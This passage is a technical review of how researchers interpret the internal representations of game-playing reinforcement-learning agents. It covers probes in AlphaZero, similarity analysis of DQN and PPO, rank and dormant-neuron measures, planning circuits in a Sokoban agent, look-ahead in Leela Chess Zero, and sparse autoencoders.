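Researchers can also probe for concepts that people use to describe a game. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

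The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some came from the evaluation code of the chess program Stockfish 8, including king safety, threats and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained a probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in training. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they used a sparse probe, which minimises

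(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where c is the true value of the concept and N the number of positions. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so the probe has to rely on few activations. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the network's input and on random numbers in place of the concept.

Many concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 of the one million training steps. Stockfish's overall evaluation, for example, was hard to predict early on, but by 64,000 steps the probe explained over 75% of its variation from the tenth block onwards. The pattern was very similar in a second training run. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were never readable, possibly because they involve too many pieces for a sparse probe.

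Threats and the balance of pieces were easiest to read in early layers and became harder to read in later ones. Later layers may have used this information and dropped it, or stored it in a nonlinear form. A probe on the last layer would have missed this information, which is another reason for caution about the PPO result in Atari.

The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look at least one move ahead.

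McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the concepts. Material, the value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training and reached a similar conclusion. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps valued material crudely and that the version from 32,000 steps had largely corrected this.

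These results don't prove that the network uses the concepts, because it may rely on something correlated with them. Intervening to check this is difficult because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, a researcher often can't remove a threat from a position without changing several other concepts. Networks with similar concepts can also play differently. In one standard opening position, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

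### Testing whether AlphaZero uses concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play in Hex, where two players fill cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They studied nine concepts in an AlphaZero agent trained on a nine-by-nine board. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

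For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes. This preserved the information on the boards but removed the meaningful patterns, so the difference in accuracy showed how much what the network had learned about Hex contributed. They also built 100 boards per concept to test the agent's play. On these boards, if the concept was one that helps a player, the agent could win only by using it.

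By the end of training, the agent used all seven helpful concepts to win. Its play began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the right moves first and the network learned them later, since the network is trained to match the search's results. The exact order is less certain because the two tests may not be equally sensitive. Concepts that could win the game immediately were easiest to read from the final layers, while those that would matter later in the game were easiest to read from the middle layers. Agents with two and four layers showed the same pattern, and Lovering and colleagues see a similar one in the chess results.

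The remaining two concepts describe cells that are not worth filling. Probes read these concepts less well, and the agent wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. It may recognise the cells and fill them anyway. AlphaZero earns the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one, so it has no reason to avoid a wasted move once it is winning.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether an error in the representation leads to an error in play, so the link between the two remains a correlation. A representation can also hold information that doesn't determine the action, as *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found for the value of actions in language-model agents. In chess, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and checked whether they could be taught. It kept those that another AI agent could learn, then had four grandmasters study example positions.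 In the puzzle game Sokoban, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes as a first step towards tracing how an agent plans.

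## How the learning algorithm shapes the representation

A probe can only find facts that a researcher has thought to test for. A more open-ended approach is to examine which game states a network represents similarly. Two networks trained with different algorithms may both win at Pong but group its states differently. These groupings show which states each algorithm has trained its network to distinguish.

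### Early maps of DQN's states

The *Nature* paper on DQN included a t-SNE map of the agent's last hidden layer. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) developed this into a method and applied it to Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded the layer's 512 activations in 120,000 states and mapped them with t-SNE. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and worked out by hand what the states in each cluster had in common.

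In Breakout, some clusters held states from before the agent finished tunneling through the bricks, and others held states from after. Seaquest's clusters differed in oxygen level and in whether the agent had picked up a diver. Pacman's clusters differed in how many bricks were left to eat. One Breakout cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states high values, as it did other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network represents how the game unfolds as well as how the screen looks.

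A simpler explanation is that DQN's last hidden layer feeds directly into its value estimates, so states that lead to similar rewards tend to be close together. An untrained network might also separate states by oxygen level or remaining bricks, since both are visible on the screen. To rely less on human judgement, Zahavy and colleagues also grouped the states with a clustering algorithm, and none of 10,000 random groupings fitted the agent's play better. However, the algorithm used the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimates, and t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are.

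Maps of separately trained networks can't be laid over one another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of activations but not the network's behaviour, so the order of the units is arbitrary. The position of a cluster is also arbitrary, because t-SNE uses only the distances between points, and a rotated or mirrored map fits the data equally well.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

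Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare recordings from different brains, avoids this problem. The researcher shows every network the same states and records one layer's activations. Within each network, the researcher then computes the similarity of every pair of states, usually with the cosine

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x and y are the lists of activations for two states. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With n states, this gives an n-by-n table for each network, and the researcher compares these tables instead of the activations.

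In this Pong example, the paddle should move up in states A and B. State C is B flipped from top to bottom, so the paddle should move down. Three networks, each with two hidden units, represent the states as follows.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Activations for B | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.56, 1.92) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Activations for C | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
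| Similarity of A and B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Similarity of B and C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks 1 and 3 look alike when compared by their activations, which are identical for states A and C. The activations of networks 1 and 2 differ for every state. Comparing the similarities between states leads to the opposite conclusion. Networks 1 and 2 both group the states that call for the same move, and their similarities have a correlation of 1. Network 3 groups the mirror images, and its similarities have a correlation of only 0.05 with those of network 1.

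As with probes, researchers also need to compare each trained network with its untrained version.

### Symmetry of the task and symmetry of the policy

Halvagal and colleagues used this method in their maze experiment to test whether DQN and PPO group states by the structure of the task or by the best move. They illustrate the difference with a two-by-two grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right and earns a reward for reaching the top-right square.

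Folding the grid along the diagonal through the goal places the top-left square on the bottom-right one. The task stays the same as long as the fold also swaps up with right and down with left. In general, a symmetry of the task consists of a map g for states and a map h for actions that together preserve the transition probabilities P and the rewards r:

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), h(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a)).

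The top-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent because each is one step from the goal. An agent that uses this equivalence has to learn only 8 action values instead of 16. This kind of reduction is called an MDP homomorphism. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.

Two states share a policy symmetry if the agent chooses the same action in both. The best move is right from the top-left square but up from the bottom-right one, so these squares don't share a policy symmetry. The bottom-left and bottom-right squares can share one because up is a good move from both, even though the bottom-left square is twice as far from the goal.

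### DQN and PPO in a maze

Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and another with PPO on a maze modelled on an experiment with mice. Reaching the goal takes six choices between two paths, and the networks see the whole maze from above. After both networks solved the maze, the researchers recorded the representation of every state and subtracted the average activations. They then compared two kinds of pairs, equivalent states and states with the same best move, to the average for all pairs.

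Training with DQN made equivalent states much more similar than average, while states with the same best move stayed near average similarity. PPO did the reverse. DQN's grouping was clearest in the fully connected layers, which fits the Atari Zoo's finding that DQN's and A2C's first-layer filters weight past frames in much the same way. PPO's grouping is also consistent with the low probe scores of PPO agents in Atari.

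The result depends on the two kinds of pair being mostly different. Only 2.4% of all pairs were equivalent in the task, while 30% shared a best move. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% shared a best move, so a network that groups equivalent states will also make some pairs with the same best move more similar. But only 5% of the pairs with the same best move were equivalent, so PPO's grouping of states by best move can't be a by-product of task symmetry.

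Another difference between DQN and PPO is that DQN trains on stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, while PPO trains on fresh play. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but from fresh play like PPO. They trained all three networks on a smaller maze with four choices. The SARSA network grouped equivalent states as the DQN network did, which suggests that the grouping depends more on learning values than on the source of the data.

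A weakness of the control is that the researchers helped the SARSA agent learn by giving it extra rewards based on its distance from the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may themselves have encouraged the network to group those states together.

It is also unclear whether DQN learned the structure of the maze or only the values of its states. Equivalent states always have the same value, and Halvagal and colleagues say that grouping this maze's states by value or by structure gives the same groups. Distinguishing the two would require a task in which many states have equal values but different roles. The main comparison also uses only one network per algorithm.

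### Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues repeated the analysis on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on Pong. Neither task has a known exact reduction, so they used mirror images as a partial substitute, flipping Cartpole's states left to right and Pong's top to bottom. For policy symmetry, they paired states in which the trained agent chose the same action.

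In a sample of 500 Cartpole states and their mirror images, both DQN and PPO showed policy symmetry, representing states with the same action similarly. Only DQN represented mirror images more similarly than random pairs.

The Pong agents came from a public collection of trained agents. DQN's representations of mirror images were slightly more similar than those of random pairs, but PPO's were not. PPO grouped states by action, but only near the end of the network and most strongly in the actor's output. This is weak evidence about how PPO represents the game, because any network that chooses actions has to separate them by the time it reaches its output layer. The small effect in DQN is more informative, but it comes from a single agent.

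### Transfer between three Atari games

If DQN learns more about a game's structure, its representation might be more useful in another game with similar structure. Halvagal and colleagues tested this in Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong with DQN, PPO and QR-DQN, a value-based method that predicts a range of possible returns. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer, and trained it on another. The table shows how the final score differed from that of agents trained only on the second game, averaged over three runs.

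| First game → second game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | +0.75 | +0.54 | −0.41 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | +1.30 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Breakout → Pong | +0.91 | +0.16 | −3.98 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | −5.89 | −1.39 | −4.17 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | +0.01 | +0.84 | −0.55 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | +0.89 | −1.50 | +1.10 |

Two of the published changes don't match the average scores beside them. PPO's loss from Breakout to Pong should be 3.79 if the averages are right, and the average for QR-DQN from Breakout to Space Invaders appears to be a misprint.

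DQN gained in five of the six transfers, QR-DQN in four and PPO in one, but most of the gains were small. DQN's score in Space Invaders rose from 19.27 to 20.17 after training on Pong, but the standard deviations were above 2. Its largest relative gain was in Breakout, from 4.15 to 5.45, and its largest change overall was a loss. Agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead showed only neutral or negative transfer, with one run per setting.

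Halvagal and colleagues suggest that DQN transferred poorly from Space Invaders to Pong because the symmetry changes direction. Space Invaders is roughly symmetric from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. But the direction also changes from Breakout to Pong and from Pong to each of the other games, and DQN improved in all three of those transfers. It hardly improved when transferred from Breakout to Space Invaders, where the direction stays the same. The results suggest that value-based agents transferred somewhat better in these games, but not that symmetry was the reason. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between symmetry and transfer is a correlation, and propose training PPO to represent task symmetries and checking whether it then transfers better.

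### Six properties and their link to transfer

A representation depends on more than the learning objective. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained all their networks with DQN but varied other parts of the training. Some networks learned only to reach a goal in a maze, while others also had a task such as predicting the next state or reconstructing the screen. The networks also differed in their activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. Some used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Others used FTA, which divides the range of possible sums into 20 bins and activates mainly the bin that the sum falls into, so most outputs are zero.

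Thirty versions with five runs each gave 150 representations. Wang and colleagues froze each one and trained a new value network on top of it for each of 173 goal positions, which makes 25,950 combinations of agent and task. They counted transfer as successful if the new agent learned faster than one that started from scratch. They then measured six properties of each representation.

| Property | What a high value means | Level in the representations that transferred best |
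|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | State values are a simple, smooth function of the representation | High |
| Dynamics awareness | States lie closer to the next state than to a random one | Medium to high |
| Diversity | The network separates states even when their values are similar | Medium to high |
| Orthogonality | Different states have nearly perpendicular representations | Medium |
| Sparsity | Few units are active in any one state | Medium |
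| Non-interference | Learning about some states does little harm to predictions for others | None singled out |

Complexity reduction is based on the average of |V(φᵢ) − V(φⱼ)| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ over pairs of states, where φ is a state's representation and V its estimated value. A low average means that the value changes gradually between representations, so the new network has less to learn. The average is then rescaled so that higher scores are better.

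Complexity reduction and diversity predicted transfer best in the ReLU networks, where lower values of either went with clearly worse transfer. Sparsity showed no clear relationship with transfer in these networks. Most FTA networks scored high on complexity reduction and diversity and transferred well, but those that transferred best had some of the lowest values in that group. Transfer did not peak at the extreme of any property, and ReLU networks with nearly equal values could transfer very differently.

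Switching from ReLU to FTA improved transfer more than any of the additional tasks did. ReLU networks did well on goals similar to the original one but often did worse than learning from scratch on dissimilar goals. A study that tested only similar goals could therefore have ranked ReLU above FTA.

The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of combinations, because all 150 networks used DQN to learn the same original goal in the same maze. Wang and colleagues also tested Rainbow on alternative versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout built into the original cartridges. Transferring its frozen representations generally worked better than learning from scratch, averaged over 15 runs. Training had greatly increased sparsity, orthogonality and, as in the maze, complexity reduction, but dynamics awareness had fallen in Space Invaders and Breakout. The Atari test compared trained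 networks only with random ones, so it can't show which property improved transfer.

### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a network uses to represent its states. The researcher puts the activations in a table, with one row per state, and computes its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which show how much the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

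(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99,

where d is the number of units. If a layer with four units has singular values of 70, 25, 4.5 and 0.5, the first two add up to 95% of the total and the first three to 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3.

The effective rank doesn't show which states a network groups together. In the Pong example above, all three networks have an effective rank of 2, but two group states by move and the third groups mirror images.

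Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effective rank of value-based agents' representations fell during training. DQN agents that learned Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play ended up using only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions, and their scores usually dropped too. The rank did not collapse when networks learned from actual returns instead of targets that included their own estimates, which suggests that learning from such targets, as DQN does, is a cause.

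Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the rank from falling. When DQN learned from recorded data, the penalty improved its scores in all 16 games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested the link between rank and score across a much wider range of settings. Higher rank went with higher scores when they varied only a few settings, but the correlation disappeared when they varied many. Some agents had low rank and high scores, and others the opposite. Across 256 configurations on Asterix and Gravitar, the correlation was strong for networks with ReLU activations but absent for those with tanh activations. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank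 by about 67 without reliably improving play.

The timing of a fall in rank matters too. Gulcehre and colleagues found that rank often dropped to a very low value within the first few updates, then rose again as the agent learned more complex behaviour. This early drop did no harm, but when rank collapsed later, the score often collapsed too. A single measurement of rank can't distinguish an agent that has barely started learning from one that has lost what it learned.

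### Dormant neurons

A related measure counts units that have almost stopped responding. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide a unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if this score is at or below a threshold τ. For example, a unit that averages 0.04 in a layer that averages 0.5 has a score of 0.08, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.

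The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained. The main analysis used five runs each on Demon Attack and Asterix, and further tests covered other games and algorithms. Removing dormant units during training did not affect the score, so they had apparently stopped contributing permanently. Changing targets seem to be the main cause. In an image-classification test, dormant units became rarer when the labels stayed fixed but more common when the researchers kept shuffling them. The number of dormant units also fell when agents trained on recorded Atari play with fixed random targets.

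Sokar and colleagues also periodically reset dormant units so that they could learn again. This improved DQN's overall score across 17 games when the agent made more updates per step than usual, whereas resetting random or highly active units made performance collapse. Counting dormant units can therefore reveal wasted capacity, and a researcher looking for meaningful units can skip the dormant ones. But the count doesn't show what the remaining units represent.

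PPO, a policy-gradient method, has similar problems, so they aren't unique to value-based methods. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on six Atari games, with five runs per setting. The actor's rank declined in five games, and performance collapsed in three. They squared the singular values before adding them up, so their ranks aren't directly comparable with those in the DQN studies. By their definition, the four-unit layer above has a rank of 2 instead of 3.

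The collapsed agents are a rare case in which behaviour can be partly inferred from these measures. All the units in the last hidden layer of the actor had become inactive, so the actor's output depended only on a constant term. Moalla and colleagues found that such an agent's action probabilities were the same in every state.

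## Tracing features and circuits inside single agents

Circuit analysis aims to explain how a network computes its activations and what later layers do with them, whereas probes show what a layer contains and measures such as rank describe its overall shape. A circuit is a group of units, and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable step of the computation, such as cancelling a planned move into a wall. Researchers hypothesise what each part does, then edit or remove it and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

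The simplest edit is ablation, which sets activations or weights to zero. Activation patching runs the network on two similar inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. Steering strengthens or adds activations to push the agent towards a particular action. As with edits along a probe's direction, an experiment is convincing when researchers predict a specific change and compare the edit's effect with that of a similar edit elsewhere.

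### Where a Sokoban agent stores its plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of how an agent plays the game. The agent was trained with IMPALA for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. It is model-free, meaning it has no separate world model in which to try out moves.

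Its recurrent network, called a DRC, has three layers of 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one cell per board square. Each cell updates based mainly on the cells next to it and the current screen. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found a meaning for 75, of which they call 59 "path channels". High activation at a square in a path channel means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from that square. If a box has to go two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Short-term path channels mainly predict the next ten steps, and long-term ones predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different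 directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and the activation then passes to a short-term channel.

In the first of two tests of these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their activations from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The number of channels alone doesn't explain the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

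Second, they edited activations to make the agent choose a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels that hold the immediate next move worked over 98% of the time, editing the box channels 86.3%, and editing the agent's own path channels 53.2%. The last figure is lower partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was. Editing along directions found by probes worked less often, 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

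### How the plan grows and how bad routes disappear

Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could read much of the planning procedure from the weights between them. Let r(x) be the activation of a "right" channel at column x, and d(x) that of a "down" channel at the same square. In simplified form, each update is

r′(x) = f(a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) + e(x) − c·d(x)),

where a, b and c are positive weights and f keeps the result within limits. The real network spreads these terms over several channels and layers.

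The term e(x) comes from the screen. It is negative at walls and positive next to boxes and targets, where it starts short pieces of route. The weight a extends a route forwards from a box, one square per update, and b extends it backwards from a target. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, so a route continues straight until something blocks it and then turns.

The same weights also remove bad routes. When a route runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back from the wall along the route, square by square, until an alternative becomes stronger. The term −c·d(x) makes directions compete, so the strongest one at a square suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps, but both stayed active after the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions.

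To test the account of dead ends, they forced the negative activations at walls to be positive. In one level, the agent then planned a route through a wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade. Editing long-term channels stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases, compared with only 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions.

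If routes grow one square at a time and the first to connect wins, the agent should prefer short routes only because they usually connect sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 steps. The agent took the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but took the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two.

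Understanding the weights also helped fix a failure on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, where the plan faded before it reached the target. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 without the change. With a multiplier of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on a 40-by-40 level.

The explanation still doesn't cover when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan.

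### Do other runs and networks plan the same way?

All these edits were to one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the same structure in four more training runs. To save time, they identified channels with an automatic rule, based on how well each channel predicts future moves, rather than labelling them all by hand again. The rule found between 28 and 38 planning channels in each of the five networks, including both short-term and long-term ones. The weights that extend routes also appeared in every network, and the competition between directions appeared in most. This is unusually good evidence that a circuit recurs across runs, but it covers only channels and weights. The researchers don't report repeating the edits on the new networks.

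Further support comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, in which Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent on a symbolic version of the board. They used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. A probe needed only the 32 activations at the square itself. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes that grew from both boxes and targets. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if the network uses the time to improve its plan.

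Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the long one or push a box along it. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of tests for the agent's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. These success rates aren't comparable with those of Taufeeque and colleagues, who tried to change single moves in ordinary levels.

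The method can also be used to reject a hypothesis. If the agent stored its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, a probe should be able to predict the action the agent will take a given number of steps later. Probes given all of a layer's activations predicted these actions only slightly better than probes given the board alone.

In preliminary tests, Bush and colleagues found similar plans in DRC agents with one and nine layers and in a 24-block network without recurrence. Edits changed the behaviour of all three, although two needed stronger edits. The basic way of storing a plan therefore does not seem to depend on one architecture, but it is less clear whether it extends to other games. In Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, a DRC agent showed little sign of the agent-movement concept from Sokoban. Probes did better when they predicted movements over only the next 16 steps,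 but the researchers reported no edits to test whether the agent uses this information.

Planning is harder to establish without editing an agent's activations. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, recurrent PPO agents explored an unfamiliar arena in widening loops and later took direct routes back to places where they had found food. Agents without recurrence did much worse, so memory helped. To explain how, a circuit analysis would have to identify the activations that encode the route and show that changing them sends the agent elsewhere.

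### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines usually examine future moves with a search program outside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network also looks ahead internally. They studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program. It is a transformer with 109 million weights and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Unlike the Sokoban agents, it learned by imitation, from games that an earlier version played using search.

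From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each one, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the computation for the original, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)).

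The player's current move is the first move, the opponent's reply is the second, and the player's next move is the third. Patching the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55.

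Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, each with a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Deleting the table entry for that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 entries together. A probe modelled on this head predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

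These results show that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how often, because the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to require it. The first two moves end on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network on a wider set of puzzles. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves ended on the same square and the third on a different one. When all three ended on different squares, no single head stood out. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though probes read the seventh poorly. In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares used by one often made the network choose the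 other, which suggests that the network considers more than one line of play.

Look-ahead doesn't necessarily determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the three analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead breaks down or still works but is overridden. It concluded that learned priors override look-ahead.

### CoinRun and the diversity hypothesis

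CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun and looked for features that detect objects. Activation maximisation, which had given mixed results in Atari, produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, so they measured how much each hidden activation contributed to the agent's value estimate.

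If a is the list of activations in a layer and F is the rest of the network, which turns them into a value, the contribution of activation i is

Aᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα.

The integral averages the activation's influence as the whole layer is scaled from zero to its actual values. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with all of the layer's activations set to zero. The researchers then combined channels with similar patterns of contributions into a few features. In the third of five convolutional layers, these features detected coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects.

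They also explained some mistakes. At one point, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved shape in the background for a coin.

Hilton and colleagues tested the buzzsaw feature by editing the next layer's weights to ignore it. Over 10,000 levels, collisions with buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures stayed about as rare as before. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore removed only about two-fifths of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

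A second edit, aimed at enemies moving left, raised collisions with them from 0.16% to 4.69%. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The article reports no measurable side effects from either edit, which doesn't fit this second increase. However, enemies can change direction, so these may have been moving left when the agent failed to react.

The researchers found interpretable features only when the agent had trained on many randomly generated levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network develops interpretable features for those aspects of a game that vary enough during training. In CoinRun, the layout of objects varies but their appearance hardly does, and the interpretable features were indeed at the level of objects. A network trained on few layouts can memorise them instead of learning general object detectors.

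To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent, which produced four ratings for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable, average | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
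| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable, while the other rated 9% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

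The comparison covers a single game and a network they had redesigned to be easier to interpret. They released agents for all 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, but did not rate those agents' features. The Sokoban results fit the hypothesis, since those agents saw 900,000 levels and developed readable channels, but those studies included no comparison agent trained on only a few levels. The submarine filter in Seaquest fits less well because Atari games don't generate new levels. But the submarine appears in many positions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how much variation is enough.

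### Sparse autoencoders

Looking for meaning in single channels works badly if one channel does several jobs. In CoinRun, some features responded to the agent's speed, displayed in a corner of the screen, and to an unrelated object elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network trained on the stored activations h of another network. An encoder turns h into a list of non-negative features z, and a decoder uses z to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

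L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using little feature activity. With β = 0.1, a reconstruction with an error of 0.5 and features summing to 3 has a loss of 0.8. One with a smaller error of 0.4 but features summing to 6 has a loss of 1.0, so training prefers the first. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

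In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to an agent for the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to place nine objects in four buckets according to a rule it is never told. This version had two possible rules. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one and bucket 1 under the other. The agent, a six-layer transformer that finished its training with A2C, typically tried one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected its first move.

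The researchers added a third term to the loss, 0.1‖G(z) − ℓ‖², which favors features from which a simple function G can predict the agent's action outputs ℓ. For each shape and bucket, they then collected the features that met a threshold: at least 80% of the decisions that activated the feature involved that shape or bucket. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket.

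These figures make the features look cleaner than they are. As a group, the features for a bucket were also active on many decisions about other buckets, so their combined precision was only 51.3%. The extra loss term explicitly encourages features that predict the chosen shape and bucket. The autoencoder also has at least 8,720 features for a representation of 256 numbers, so matches could easily arise by chance.

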